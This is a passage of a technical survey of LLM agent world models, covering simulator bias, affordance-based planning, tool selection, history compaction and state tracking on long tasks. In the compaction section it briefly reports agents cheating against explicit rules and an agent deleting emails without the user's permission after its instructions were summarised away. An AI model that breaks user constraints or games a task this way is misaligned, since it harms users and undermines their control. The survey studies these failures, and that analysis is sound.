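A planner can be too optimistic even if its simulator has no bias. Suppose every available plan has a 50 per cent chance of success, and the simulator is equally likely to estimate 40 or 60 per cent for each, independently. Its estimates are right on average. With two plans, the higher estimate is 60 unless both are 40, so it averages

0.75 × 60 + 0.25 × 40 = 55 per cent.

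With ten plans, the highest estimate is almost always 60. The plan the agent picks still succeeds half the time, so considering more plans has raised the estimate without raising the chance of success.

The errors can also lead to a worse choice. If the agent also has a plan with a 55 per cent chance of success, and the simulator estimates that chance correctly, the agent should pick it, but at least one of the ten uncertain plans will almost certainly look better. Running the simulator again on the chosen plan would expose the overestimate if the errors vary between runs. It wouldn't help if the simulator always omits the same failure, because a plan prone to that failure will look good every time.

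Ni and colleagues found this pattern in Diplomacy. In each movement phase, their agent generated several sets of orders, and a simulator predicted the board after each. When the simulator received only the agent's orders, the predicted gain of the chosen set rose with the number of candidates, but the real gain didn't. When the simulator received every player's orders, using it to choose from ten candidates worked nearly as well as using the real engine.

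Ni and colleagues also changed the agent's orders in ways that made no difference to the real next board. The two fine-tuned models, given only the agent's orders, still predicted a difference in 52 and 60 per cent of cases. Ni and colleagues think some of the noise arises because the models implicitly predict different orders for the opponents each time the agent's orders change. A planner would then be comparing its options against different opponents' orders.

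### Simulators as tools

A designer can decide when an agent should use a simulator. In WebShop, checking out ends the task and can't be undone, so Li and colleagues had agents simulate the checkout first and go ahead only if the simulator predicted success. When agents could run up to two of these simulations, all seven improved, by between 1 percentage point (Claude Sonnet 4.5) and 16 (GPT-4-turbo). Allowing more simulations did not steadily increase the benefit. The method helped even though the simulator was far from perfect, but Li and colleagues knew in advance which action was irreversible.

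Agents do worse when they have to decide for themselves whether to simulate an action. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, let nine models that accept both images and text simulate actions before taking them. The tasks were crossing a frozen lake, navigating a building, moving objects with a robot arm, and Sokoban. The simulator was an exact copy of the environment, so errors in its predictions can't explain the results.

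| Model | Tasks in which it used the simulator | Success without access | Success with access |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27% | 27% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 18% | 40% | 36% |
| GPT-5-mini | 61% | 41% | 43% |
| GPT-5 | 21% | 47% | 48% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 99.6% | 35% | 27% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 66% | 42% | 38% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7% | 20% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 53% | 40% | 34% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 22% | 37% | 33% |

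Access to a perfect simulator lowered the success of six models and barely helped the rest. Judging from the usage rates, each model attempted about 700 tasks, so a change of 4 points or less in any one model could be due to chance, but no model clearly benefited. Agents that had to simulate before acting did even worse. For questions about images, the simulator was a video generator. GPT-5 never used it, and accuracy hardly changed for any model.

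*Qwen-AgentWorld* argues that an agent able to predict feedback before acting can in principle do no worse than one that can't. An ideal agent could ignore an unhelpful prediction. In Qian and colleagues' procedure, however, each simulated step counts toward the step limit, just as a real action does. An agent forced to simulate every action might therefore have only half as many real moves, which could account for some of the drop.

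Qian and colleagues identified several kinds of misuse, with GPT-4o helping to classify the cases. Agents often simulated repeatedly without making progress, or went round in loops. Agents that called the simulator more often tended to fail more, though harder tasks may also have prompted more calls. Some agents trusted their earlier reasoning over the simulated result. The simulated results also went into the same record as real observations, so the agents had to keep the two apart. (False claims about the state that persist in the context come up again among the failures on long tasks.)

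Agents also generated only a single deterministic future. They often used the simulator to confirm a choice they had already made. Even an exact simulator can't reveal a better action if the agent never simulates that action. Qian and colleagues suggest that agents propose several hypotheses, simulate each and compare the results. They also suggest training agents with rewards for varied, informative simulations and penalties for running too many, but they have not tested either proposal.

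## Agents that model only some of their possible actions

A simulator predicts the result of one action at a time, so a planner must choose which actions to simulate. Simulating all of them takes too long, but a planner that simulates only a few may miss the one it needs. Khimya Khetarpal and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied this trade-off in *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, using two theorems and experiments on a simulated robot arm. Their partial models cover only the robot's affordances.

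### Intents and affordances

The robot's actions are abstract. "Pick up the orange block and put it at this position" counts as one action, and a separate program works out the joint movements. Each action has an intent, which specifies what should happen when the robot takes that action in a given state. Formally, an intent is a probability distribution over whole sequences of states and actions, so it can allow several ways of picking up a block.

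An action is an affordance in a state if the intended distribution and the real one differ by at most *ζ*, under a distance measure the designer chooses. For example, the intent of "pick up the block" might be that the block ends up in the gripper. The action is an affordance when the gripper is next to the block, because it achieves this intent, but not when the gripper is across the room, because it closes on nothing.

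Whether an action counts as an affordance depends heavily on how the designer writes the intent. If the intent of "delete the file" is only that the file will be gone, deleting it is an affordance even when another program needs it. An intent that also required other programs to keep working would rule out the deletion in that case.

Some affordances carry over from one task to another. The robot can pick up a red block with nothing on top of it whether it is building a tower or clearing the table, but it can put one block inside another only in the few tasks that include a hollow block of the right size. Khetarpal and colleagues call an affordance robust if the chance that it fails to achieve its intent in a randomly drawn task is at most *δ*.

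### What a competent agent's policy reveals

Theorem 1 extends the result of Richens and colleagues, who showed how to calculate transition probabilities from a capable agent's choices. Their agent never exceeds a given failure rate, but Theorem 1 allows the agent's regret on a task to exceed *ζ* with a probability of at most *δ*. Regret is the best possible chance of success minus the agent's own chance.

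A researcher again offers bets on how often an action will have a certain result in *N* attempts, and looks for the point where the agent switches sides. Since the agent may now get some bets wrong, the researcher picks the switching point that contradicts the fewest of its choices. For any margin *ε*, the chance that the estimated probability is wrong by *φ* + *ε* or more is at most

*ρ*^(*Nε*) / (1 − *ρ*),

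where *φ* = ½√((1 + *ζ*) / (*N*(1 − *ζ*))) and *ρ* = 2√(*δ*(1 − *δ*)).

The term *φ* covers the error that a regret of up to *ζ* allows, and *ε* covers the bets on which the agent does worse than that. Take *ζ* = 0.1, *δ* = 0.05 and 100 attempts. Then *φ* is 0.055, and the chance of an error above 0.105 is at most 2.8 per cent. (The theorem as stated uses the depth of the task in place of *N*, but, as in Richens and colleagues' proof, 100 attempts take a depth of 201.)

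The error bound is again weak for rare outcomes. For an outcome with a probability of 0.01, a sharper formula in the proof reduces *φ* to 0.011, but *ε* stays the same. The estimate could still be wrong by 0.06, six times the probability.

The theorem also assumes that the agent's failures on different tasks are independent. This is doubtful, because all the bets about one action depend on the same knowledge. An agent that misunderstands a website's checkout form will probably get most of the bets about that form wrong, and the researcher will then recover a wrong probability. The result covers only afforded actions, so it doesn't imply that the agent knows what happens when it pulls a block from the bottom of a tower.

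### A short list with an action missing

Suppose only one sequence of five actions solves a task, and a planner tries random five-action sequences until it finds the right one. With 20 possible actions, the planner needs 20⁵ = 3.2 million trials on average. If it considers only four afforded actions, and the solution uses only those, it needs an average of 4⁵ = 1,024.

But if the solution needs an action that isn't on the list, the planner never succeeds. To fix this, the planner picks one of the listed actions with probability 1 − *ε* at each step and one of the omitted actions with probability *ε*. Here *ε* is a setting of the search, not a margin of error. With *ε* = 0.2, each of the four listed actions has a probability of 0.8/4 = 0.2 and each of the 16 omitted actions has a probability of 0.2/16 = 0.0125. If the solution needs four listed actions and one omitted action, a trial succeeds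 with probability 0.2⁴ × 0.0125 = 0.00002, so the planner needs 50,000 trials on average.

The best value of *ε* depends on how many of the needed actions are missing, which isn't known in advance. An adaptive version therefore draws a new *ε* before each trial from 2*L* + 3 evenly spaced values between 0 and 1, where *L* is the length of the sequence. Despite its name, it doesn't use the results of failed trials. According to Theorem 2, it needs at most *e*(2*L* + 3) times as many trials as the best fixed *ε* for each task, where *e* ≈ 2.718. For five steps, this factor is about 35.

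The table applies these formulas to the example. Trying all 20 actions equally takes 3.2 million trials in every row.

| Needed actions missing from the list | Listed actions only | Fixed *ε* = 0.2 | Adaptive *ε* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,024 | 3,125 | 5,300 |
| 1 | never succeeds | 50,000 | 135,000 |
| 2 | never succeeds | 800,000 | 1.1 million |
| 3 | never succeeds | 12.8 million | 4.3 million |

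The adaptive version needs about two to five times as many trials here as the best fixed value, which is much better than its guarantee. Using a list that omits three of the five needed actions is worse than using no list.

These figures apply to a blind search that learns only whether a whole sequence succeeded. A planner that can recognise partial progress needs far fewer trials, so it gains less from a short list of actions. The repair also requires the planner to know what the omitted actions are and be able to simulate them, as with the exceptions in a reduced model.

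### Moving blocks on a table

Khetarpal and colleagues tested partial models on a simulated table, where a robot arm had to move coloured blocks close together. A language model, which they don't name, predicted the state after each action from a text description and four worked examples. In the full version, the planner could simulate any action. In the partial version, the language model first listed the affordances, following written rules such as that a block can move only if nothing is on top of it. For three blocks, they also tried a version in which a program supplied the correct affordances.

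The planner ran only four simulations per search. Each simulation added one state to the search tree, then continued with random actions for up to ten states. None of the versions included the repair for omitted actions.

| Measure | Full model | Partial model | Partial model, correct affordances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 blocks: average reward in the search | 0 | 3.75 | 5.0 |
| 3 blocks: calls to the language model | 40 | 43 | 16 |
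| 3 blocks: steps to finish the task | over 10 (unfinished) | 5 | 2 |
| 5 blocks: average reward in the search | 0.09 | 0.22 | not reported |
| 5 blocks: reward when acting | 0.79 | 1.56 | not reported |
| 7 blocks: reward when acting | −0.84 | 0.21 | not reported |

Each figure is an average over only four runs, but the partial model's lead when acting is about three times its standard error with both five and seven blocks, so it is probably real. Its lead in the rewards collected along imagined paths is small enough to be noise.

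It is less clear why the partial model did better. The full model may have scored zero only because four simulations are too few for a search over every action, and nobody tried more. The rules about valid moves may also have given the partial model information that the full model lacked. Testing a planner restricted to a random list of actions of the same length would have shown how much of the gain came from choosing the right actions. The partial model also made slightly more calls to the language model than the full one, probably because it had to work out the affordances as well as the results. The large reduction in calls appeared only when a program supplied the affordances.

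In a separate demonstration, Khetarpal and colleagues used the simulator itself as the planner's world model, so its predictions were perfect, and varied the accuracy of the affordances. Wrong affordances still made the search fail badly. Khetarpal's earlier paper *What can I do here?* found a milder trade-off in grid worlds. Planning only over affordances saved more time on larger grids, but a more selective set led to worse plans when actions could fail.

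### Actions that open up other actions

A list of affordances goes out of date as the agent acts. In Craftax, a game of gathering and crafting, a player can mine stone only after making a wooden pickaxe. A planner that simulates making the pickaxe has to update its list before it simulates the next step.

*AGWM* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a world model that keeps a separate record of which abilities the agent has and which it could gain next. The model is a small neural network, not a language model. In MiniHack, a dungeon game, its prediction error grew 5.5-fold between the first and eighth imagined steps, compared with 74-fold for an ordinary world model. But Zhang and colleagues gave it a fixed chart of which abilities depend on which and trained it on the true set of available actions at every step, and an agent on an unfamiliar website has neither. The model also adds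 abilities to its record as the agent gains them but has no comparable way of removing them, so it is better suited to collecting tools than to avoiding dead ends.

### Deciding which tools to show an agent

A language model agent's possible actions are often calls to software tools, and there may be hundreds or thousands of these tools. Many designers show the agent only the tools whose descriptions resemble the user's request. *ToolChoiceConfusion* (Suresh Babu and Iyer, 2026) argues that a tool can be relevant and still be the wrong one to show at that moment. If a user wants to move a dentist appointment, the tools for creating, deleting and updating events are all relevant, but the agent has to find the event before it can update it.

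The filter lists what information each tool needs and what it produces. It searches for the shortest chain of tools that leads to the goal, then shows the agent only the first tool in that chain. In the example, the agent sees only "search events", and then only "update event". Over 102 synthetic tasks with 100 tools and four language models, the filter used about 90 per cent fewer tokens than showing every tool. It succeeded as often as the strongest alternative that also worked out chains of tools.

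When the filter shows the language model only one tool, the filter does the planning and the language model only fills in the details. The filter's world model is very restricted. In it, every tool works, and its results only add to what the agent has. For example, the agent still has an event's identifier after deleting the event, so the filter could plan to update an event that no longer exists. If the filter finds no chain of tools, it shows no tools and the task fails. Suresh Babu and Iyer suggest asking the user or searching for tools by relevance in that case.

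If nobody has written down what the tools need and produce, the designer has to decide how many to show the agent. Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?*, ranked 50 candidate tools for each of 600 requests. A fixed list of the top five contained the right tool 64.7 per cent of the time. A small learned program that chose the length of the list for each request included the right tool 61.9 per cent of the time, with 4.4 tools on average. When the right tool ranked sixth to twentieth, the program included it in 16.7 per cent of cases, while the fixed list always missed it. When the right tool ranked second to fifth, the program missed it in a quarter of cases. Compared with the fixed list, the program therefore included the right tool for about 13 more requests but missed it for about 30 others.

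Shorter lists of options can improve an agent's choice as well as save computation, provided that they still include the right one. In a check with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model chose the right tool 93.1 per cent of the time with lists of varying length and 87.1 per cent when it always saw five tools.

*Lookahead-R* (Wu, Guo and Li, 2026) goes further and predicts whether each tool will work. An ordinary search first produces a shortlist of tools. A fine-tuned Llama-3-8B then predicts each tool's response, usefulness, delay and risk of failure, and a tree search drops the tools that look slow or likely to fail. For example, suppose a user uploads a film poster and asks who the director is. A text-only search tool closely matches the question, but it needs the film's title, so the model predicts that it will fail and the search moves on to a tool that accepts images.

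Lookahead-R selected far fewer failing tools when it predicted failures. On 1,000 requests that needed a single tool, 4.1 per cent of the tools it selected failed, compared with 28.3 per cent when Wu and colleagues made the planner assume that every tool would work. Lookahead-R did not outperform all rivals in ranking tools, although Wu and colleagues claim that it did. On a score where 100 is a perfect ranking of the top five, it led on the most complex requests, with 91.4 against 90.2 for the best rivals, but trailed on single-tool requests, with 89.8 against 92.7.

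Wu and colleagues also added irrelevant tools to the training data and labelled them as failed without running them, so the model may learn to predict failure for a tool that would run but has nothing to do with the request. Every failure carries the same penalty, whether it is an error message about a missing title or a payment that goes through twice.

### Proposing a whole plan at a time

A planner can also work without a list. *Query-Efficient Planning with Language Models* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes Boomerang, a method in which a language model writes a complete plan and an exact world model checks it step by step. If a step is impossible, the language model receives the error message and a record of how far the plan got, and writes a new plan from the start. The language model narrows the options by proposing only plans it rates as plausible, but no action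 is excluded.

The test allowed 20 checks of single actions per problem, because in robotics each check can involve a slow physical calculation. Boomerang solved 78 per cent of 600 block-stacking problems, compared with 63 per cent for the best classical planner and 52 per cent for ReAct, which chooses one action at a time. Two methods in which a search program used the language model to propose actions and rate states solved 37 and 29 per cent. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues explain that these methods judged each state without the history of earlier attempts, so they could keep exploring a part of the problem that did not lead to a solution. Boomerang could drop its whole approach and start again.

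The language models are from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages are weak evidence about current models. Starting again also requires a world model that the agent can reset, and a live website usually can't be reset. On long problems, Boomerang often proposed plans that had already failed. The program stores earlier results, so repeating a plan requires no new checks, but it does require another call to the language model and lengthens a history that the model was already failing to use.

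## Replacing the interaction history with a compact state

An agent that writes a new plan after every failure, as Boomerang does, builds up a long record of what went wrong. Most language model agents build up a similar record on any task, and the language model rereads all of it before each action. Keeping everything is a natural default because nobody has to decide in advance what will matter.

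However, the total amount of rereading grows faster than the number of steps. If every step adds 50 tokens, the model reads 2,750 tokens in total over 10 steps and 252,500 over 100. Accuracy can also fall as contexts grow. *Slipstream* (2026) cites reported drops of 13.9 to 85 per cent, even when all the relevant information is still there. Contexts also have a maximum length, so an agent on a long enough task has to drop part of the history.

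### What a summary has to preserve

For an optimal planner, a belief state would be an ideal summary of the interaction history, because histories that lead to the same belief call for the same best action. But computing a belief state requires a full model of the environment, and a language model may not use the belief state well. In *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents*, Chittepu and colleagues therefore judge an agent state by how well a particular agent performs with it. The state is sufficient if the agent stays as competent as it was with the full history, and the ideal state is the smallest sufficient one.

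They compare three tests of competence, from the strictest to the loosest:

- The agent chooses its actions with nearly the same probabilities as it would with the full history.
- The agent succeeds at nearly the same rate, whatever actions it takes.
- The agent's success rate may rise, but must not fall by more than a set amount.

Suppose an agent with the full history finds a mug in 80 per cent of kitchens, usually by searching the cupboards first. With a summary instead, it searches the worktops first and still succeeds 80 per cent of the time. The summary fails the test of behaviour but passes the other two. If the success rate rose to 90 per cent, the summary would also fail a test that allows a change of at most 5 percentage points in either direction, even though the agent does better.

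For tasks that end in success or failure, Chittepu and colleagues prove that

loss of success ≤ absolute change in success ≤ sum over all steps of the average difference in action probabilities.

A summary that passes a strict test also passes the looser ones at the same tolerance, much as with the merging rules for state abstractions. The behaviour test is very demanding on long tasks because a difference of 1 percentage point at each of 50 steps adds up to 50 points, even if the agent succeeds just as often.

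The looser tests allow smaller states, but they detect only changes that affect the score. If an agent starts deleting files that the user wanted to keep, a test of behaviour will detect the change, but a test of success will miss it unless the score counts those files.

### Learning rules for updating the state

Chittepu and colleagues use the loosest test. Their agent starts with an empty state and updates it after every step by the rule

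*zₜ* = *φ*(*zₜ₋₁*, *oₜ*, *aₜ₋₁*).

Here *z* is the agent state, *o* is the new observation and *a* is the action that led to it. The function *φ* is an ordinary Python program, so updating the state doesn't require calling a language model. The language model's prompt contains the task instructions and the current state, but not the history.

A genetic search finds the program. GPT-5.6 Luna changes one existing program or combines two, and the agent tests the result on training tasks. A program is acceptable if the agent achieves at least 90 per cent of the success it has with the full history and reads fewer tokens than with the initial program. If a program is not acceptable, the language model compares runs that used it with full-history runs, looks for missing information and revises the program, up to three times. The first program the model wrote was acceptable for only two of the ten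 task families.

The agent, also based on GPT-5.6 Luna, performed household chores in ALFWorld and science experiments in ScienceWorld. The table gives token counts from one evaluation and success rates averaged over three.

| Task family | Tokens per step, full history | Tokens per step, learned state | Success, full history | Success, learned state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick & Place | 281 | 82 | 99% | 96% |
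| Look in Light | 296 | 247 | 98% | 100% |
| Clean & Place | 519 | 245 | 70% | 73% |
| Heat & Place | 555 | 172 | 78% | 85% |
| Cool & Place | 561 | 167 | 75% | 73% |
| Two Objects | 430 | 402 | 92% | 89% |
| Lifespan | 260 | 136 | 86% | 92% |
| Forces | 394 | 412 | 64% | 69% |
| Classification | 395 | 169 | 44% | 46% |
| Genetics | 401 | 247 | 69% | 86% |

The learned states cut the agent's input by up to 71 per cent in ALFWorld and 57 per cent in ScienceWorld. Over all 254 test tasks, success was 1.7 percentage points higher than with the full history, with a 95 per cent interval from −1.8 to +5.3, so a large average loss is unlikely. The four ScienceWorld families have only 12 to 16 test tasks each, too few to judge separately. In Forces, for example, the full-history agent scored 42, 92 and 58 per cent in its three evaluations. Both agents had the same information in that family, because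 the learned program keeps the last 40 steps and no episode is longer.

The choice of information mattered as well as the amount, since the agent's success was 10 points lower with the most recent steps, cut to about the same length, than with the learned state. The learned state also saves more tokens on longer tasks. In BabyAI, where an agent searches nine rooms for an object over up to 576 steps, the full history reached 27,500 tokens per call while the learned state stayed at about 250, and the average reduction was 95 per cent. The difference in success between the full history and the learned state was not statistically significant, though 50 test episodes may be too few to detect a moderate loss.

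For Pick & Place, the search used 2 million tokens to write and criticize programs. The agent saves 199 tokens per step, so it has to take about 10,000 steps to recover them. This estimate leaves out the 768 trial episodes.

### What the learned states contain

The states come from readable programs, so anyone can check what information they keep. The Pick & Place state records where the agent is, what it is holding, which places it has searched and which phase of the task it is in. Once the agent sees the target, the program clears its list of places still to search. For Two Objects, the search for programs found nothing better than keeping the last 40 steps of the interaction history.

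Chittepu and colleagues also hid one group of fields at a time from the language model, while the program kept updating the full state. Hiding the progress fields lowered success by 36 points, hiding the record of places searched lowered it by 29, and hiding the agent's current location lowered it by only 5. Hiding the goal had no measurable effect, because the goal is already in the instructions.

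How often an agent mentions a detail is a poor guide to whether it needs that detail. In ALFWorld, the fields that track progress made up only 2.4 per cent of the language model's references to the state, yet hiding them hurt performance the most. In Clean & Place tasks, hiding the record of which objects were clean cut the success rate from 73 to 4 per cent, because the agent kept cleaning the same object until it ran out of steps.

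The Pick & Place program has no field for cleanliness, so its state would probably be insufficient for Clean & Place. Chittepu and colleagues learned a separate program for each task family and did not test any program on a family other than its own. Within ALFWorld's families, the programs worked in unseen rooms. They also worked with a different language model, Qwen-3.5-397B, which had a success rate 1.5 points lower with the compact state than with the full history (95 per cent interval −5.9 to +2.5).

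### A detail that matters ten steps later

Suppose an agent is arranging a trip. It reads on the hotel's website that reception closes at 10 p.m., but the flight lands at 6 p.m., so the closing time doesn't matter. At step 8, the agent replaces its history with a note that the hotel is booked for Friday. At step 18, the airline cancels the flight. The agent can choose a £90 flight that lands in the afternoon or a £60 flight that lands at 11 p.m. It picks the cheaper one, and the traveller arrives to find the hotel locked.

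Between steps 8 and 17, the agent would have acted the same way with or without the closing time, so the note would have been sufficient even under the strict test of behaviour if that test had covered only those steps.

A search over programs could miss this detail too. Chittepu and colleagues used 12 training tasks for each ALFWorld family. If the airline cancels one flight in twenty, the chance that none of 12 training trips includes a cancellation is 0.95¹², or 54 per cent. Even if one trip did include a cancellation, an agent that failed only on that trip would still succeed on 11 of 12, within the 10 per cent loss the search allows.

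The agent could keep the old record in a file and consult it when necessary. *You don't need long context* (2026) distinguishes information that must be in the context from information that an agent can retrieve when needed. But the agent has to realize that there is something to retrieve, and a note about a booked hotel gives it no reason to check when reception closes.

### Summaries written by a language model

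Many coding agents replace their history automatically. When the context nears a limit, the controlling program has a language model summarize the work so far, discards the old text and continues from the summary. Developers call this compaction. According to *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026), it removes 90 to 99 per cent of the tokens, with no guarantee that two runs will keep the same information.

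In *ACON*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) improve the instructions for summarizing an agent's history. They collect tasks that the agent completes with its full history but fails with a summary. A language model compares the history with the summary, identifies what was lost and revises the instructions. In a second round, the model examines successful runs and revises the instructions to leave out information the agent didn't use.

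ACON, a method for compressing an agent's history, was tested with GPT-4.1 on 168 tasks in AppWorld, a set of simulated phone apps. The agent completed 56.0 per cent of the tasks with its full history, 43.5 per cent with ordinary summaries and 56.5 per cent with ACON's summaries, which also reduced the maximum context length by 26 per cent compared with the full history. But on the 63 hardest tasks, success fell from 39.7 per cent with the full history to 30.2 per cent with ACON. This is a difference of only six tasks, but every other compression method tested also did worse than the full history on the hardest tasks.

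The agent also took 41 per cent more steps with ACON's summaries, perhaps because it had to find lost information again. Kang and colleagues estimate that ACON cuts the cost of a task from $0.33 to $0.29. Their estimate leaves out the discounts that providers may offer for rereading unchanged text, which would make keeping the full history cheaper. In a test with a smaller model, the median time per task rose from 73 to 88 seconds.

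ACON learns what to keep from failures, so it isn't trained to keep an instruction that doesn't affect the score. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, show that ordinary compaction often loses such instructions. They ran agents on three sets of long tasks: replicating research papers, rebuilding programs and training small language models. Compacting at 160,000 tokens instead of 380,000 made no measurable difference to the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4. GPT-5.3-Codex did worse at replicating papers with the lowest limit, scoring 0.38 compared with about 0.60 at limits of 260,000 tokens or more. The study covered only a few tasks from each set and ran each task twice, so it could have missed small effects.

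The instructions for rebuilding programs included three rules against cheating, such as not using the internet. On average, the first summary left out 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, even though the compaction prompt explicitly asked for constraints that should persist. Each summary replaces the whole history, so a rule missing from one summary cannot reappear in the next. The average number of missing rules per summary ranged from 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6 to 2.73 for GPT-5.3-Codex.

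The missing rules don't explain when agents began to cheat, because the cheating started before the first compaction. Salle and colleagues suggest that breaking a rule may instead make agents less likely to restate it.

They think scores hold up because an agent can check its progress by rereading its own files, while the rules exist only in the context. The same pattern appeared in 44 real coding sessions. Summaries kept 81 per cent of users' instructions overall, but lost 36 per cent of those about how to work and 37 per cent of those about what to leave alone, compared with only 6 per cent of those about what to build.

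*Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) shows how such a loss can affect behaviour. An agent based on gpt-oss-120b had to suggest emails to delete, and the user told it not to act until given permission. It deleted nothing before compaction, but afterwards, when prompted only to continue, it deleted emails without permission in 30 per cent of sessions.

One remedy is to exempt instructions from the summary. *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory* (2026) tested the compression program LLMLingua-2 on agents' configurations. Only 18 per cent of constraints survived when the program cut the text to a quarter of its length, and 2 per cent when it cut it to a tenth. Adding a simple program that recognized constraints and put them back raised these figures to 65 and 60 per cent. This would help preserve a rule against deleting emails, but not a reception's closing time, which doesn't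 look like a rule.

A summary can also contain claims that the history doesn't support. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) surveyed 29 compaction prompts and found that most ask for decisions and next steps as well as facts. Its remedy checks each entry against the environment's outputs and the previous summary, and removes those without support. (Such errors can spread through later steps, as the failures on long tasks show.)

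### Facts from earlier attempts

An agent that can attempt a task several times can also learn from earlier attempts which details matter. *Fact-Augmented Lookahead Planning for LLM Agents* (Holt, Luyten et al., 2026) describes LWM-Planner, which extracts short facts after each attempt, such as where an object is or which action leads to failure. A filter keeps the facts that are consistent with good predictions. On the next attempt, a language model uses these facts to propose actions, simulate their results and estimate the value of the resulting states.

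The planner uses these facts alongside the recent history. It collected more reward than ReAct and planners that searched without facts in a frozen-lake game, ALFWorld and a small version of Crafter. An earlier version of the paper, *Improving LLM Agent Planning with In-Context Learning via Atomic Fact Augmentation* (2025), bounds the loss of an idealized planner. The bound grows with prediction errors and when the facts fail to distinguish states that differ in important ways. The 2026 version offers this reasoning as motivation and claims no formal guarantee for the real planner.

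Filtering by prediction could keep details that an agent doesn't need yet. For example, reception's closing time helps to predict what will happen to a traveller who arrives late, even if every traveller so far has arrived early. But the facts come from the agent's own experience, so it may learn the closing time only after a traveller has found the door locked. Like PlanU, the method therefore suits tasks that the agent can safely restart.

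### Probabilities outside the language model

A list of facts doesn't record how sure the agent should be of each one. *Belief-State Engine* (Chattopadhayay and Halder, 2026) tracks this uncertainty with a separate program that updates a belief state by Bayes' rule. The language model receives only the resulting probabilities and chooses the action.

They tested the engine on a standard problem in which a tiger waits behind one of two doors. Opening the safe door earns 10 points and opening the other loses 100. Listening costs 1 point and reveals the correct side 85 per cent of the time. After one report, opening the door that seems safe has an expected value of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5. After two matching reports, the probability that they are right is

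0.85² / (0.85² + 0.15²) = 0.97,

and the expected value rises to about +6.7. The agent should therefore wait for at least two reports.

With the engine, GPT-4o chose the safe door in 38 of 40 episodes. An agent that saw only the latest report and another that described its belief in words each succeeded in 32, because both opened a door after the first report. This suggests that the engine helps, but in a separate run of 25 episodes, an agent using the same engine succeeded in only 21. The comparison with the agent that described its belief in words is also weak, because its recorded belief never moved from 50–50, the value Chattopadhayay and Halder assigned to any text without usable numbers.

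On a second task, attacking a simulated computer network with 64 possible hidden states, the engine gave no clear advantage in average score. In their abstract, Chattopadhayay and Halder claim improvements on both tasks and list six rival methods, but they ran only two of these and left out both classical planners.

The engine also needs the possible states and their probabilities in advance. Each additional yes-or-no fact doubles the number of states. Bayes' rule can't raise a probability from zero, so no observation can add a state that the designer left out. An engine that tracked only flight delays could not record that the hotel's reception closes at 10 p.m.

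## Failures on long tasks, in benchmarks and in use

If a traveller finds her hotel locked, the agent that booked it may have lost the reception's closing time, recorded the wrong time, or had the right time and failed to use it. Its developers need to know which of these happened before they can fix the agent.

### Causes of failure

A restricted or mistaken world model can spoil a long task in four ways:

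| Cause | Example | What would have helped |
|---|---|---|
| The agent drops a detail it needs | Its notes omit the time when reception closes | Keeping the detail |
| The agent writes down a false claim and reuses it | Its notes say the hotel is booked, but the payment failed | Checking the claim against the booking |
| The agent treats a possible outcome as impossible | Its plan has nothing for a cancelled flight | Adding the outcome to the model |
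| The agent doesn't notice that its model no longer fits | The airline emails a new departure time, and the agent keeps using the old one | Comparing observations with predictions |

These causes often combine. An agent that leaves a failed payment out of its notes may later write that the hotel is booked, and then overlook the hotel's reminder that payment is due. Failing to notice a problem is especially damaging because it prevents replanning, which could repair many of the other errors.

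The traveller is locked out in every case, so researchers can't identify the cause from the result alone. They need to know both the true state and what the agent took it to be at each step. They can record both in a simulated world, but rarely in a real one.

### Losing track of the state

In *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition*, Song and Cai (2026) asked whether agents lose track of the state before they start to choose impossible actions, and whether this happens gradually as tasks grow or suddenly at a critical size.

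Song and Cai's agent solves puzzles by moving objects between rooms and containers to complete a series of subgoals. Nothing in the puzzles is random. The size of a puzzle is its total number of rooms, containers and items. A puzzle of size 10, for example, has three rooms, three containers, four items and three subgoals. They also varied how many preconditions each subgoal has.

At each step, the agent calls a language model once to choose an action, again to rewrite a full description of the state after the result, and a third time to judge whether the action was valid. Song and Cai score the description by dividing the number of facts it shares with the true state by the number of facts that appear in either. If the true state has 20 facts and the description contains 18 of them plus two false ones, the score is 18/22, or 0.82.

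With one precondition per subgoal, Claude Haiku 4.5 went from solving every puzzle to solving almost none within a few sizes:

| Puzzle size | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| 10–12 | 100% |
| 13 | 78% |
| 14 | 52% |
| 15 | 1% |
| 16–20 | 0–6% |

Part of this steep fall comes from the scoring. A puzzle counts as solved only if the agent completes all of it, so a small rise in errors per step can greatly reduce the number of puzzles solved. Suppose that each puzzle took 40 steps and that any error meant failure. The success rates for sizes 13, 14 and 15 would then correspond to error rates of about 0.6, 1.6 and 10 per cent per step. The last increase is still large, but less dramatic than the fall in success from 52 to 1 per cent.

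The agent may also have run out of steps. Each puzzle in this scan had a limit of 40 steps, and larger puzzles probably take longer. Song and Cai argue that the limit doesn't set the boundary, because changing it from 22 to 55 steps in another condition left success between 0 and 12 per cent. But success in that condition rose to 32 per cent with 80 steps. The condition also used puzzles of size 10 with six preconditions per subgoal, and they did not report the same test at size 15, where the collapse occurred.

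Other models declined less abruptly, or at least nobody measured them finely enough to tell. GPT-4o-mini solved 92 per cent of the puzzles at size 10 and 46 per cent at size 20 with one precondition per subgoal. With four preconditions, it solved 64 per cent and none. Song and Cai estimate the size at which each model solves half the puzzles with one precondition: 14 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 15.6 for GPT-4o and 18.9 for GPT-4o-mini. They conclude that stronger models reach the boundary later, but here the small GPT-4o-mini outlasted the larger GPT-4o. (GPT-4o did better at size 10 with six preconditions.)

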